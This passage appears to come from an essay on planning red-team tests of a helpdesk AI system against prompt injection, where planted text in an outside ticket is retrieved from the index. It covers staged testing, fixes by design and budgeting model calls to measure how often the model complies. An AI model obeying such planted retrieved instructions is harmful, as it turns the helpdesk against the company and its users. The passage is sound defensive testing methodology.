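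Testing in stages takes less work and reserves repeated trials for the decisions that need them. The team should first look for one working exploit. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that much red teaming serves as an "existence proof" and needs no success rate. If the company can close the route completely, for example by excluding outside tickets from the index, it should do so and check the change by inspection.

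If the available fix only makes success less likely, the team should find out which questions retrieve the planted text, then measure compliance on those, starting with the most harmful goals that the company can't block by design. If the helpdesk team can make 200 model calls, it could run each of the 12 questions that retrieve the ticket five times, using 60 calls. If the attack succeeds 60% of the time on a question, there is only a 1% chance that all five runs will fail, but if it succeeds 10% of the time, that chance is 59%. The team could therefore use some of the remaining 140 calls to rerun questions where the attack hadn't yet succeeded, and keep the rest for testing the patch with both the old ticket and new ones.
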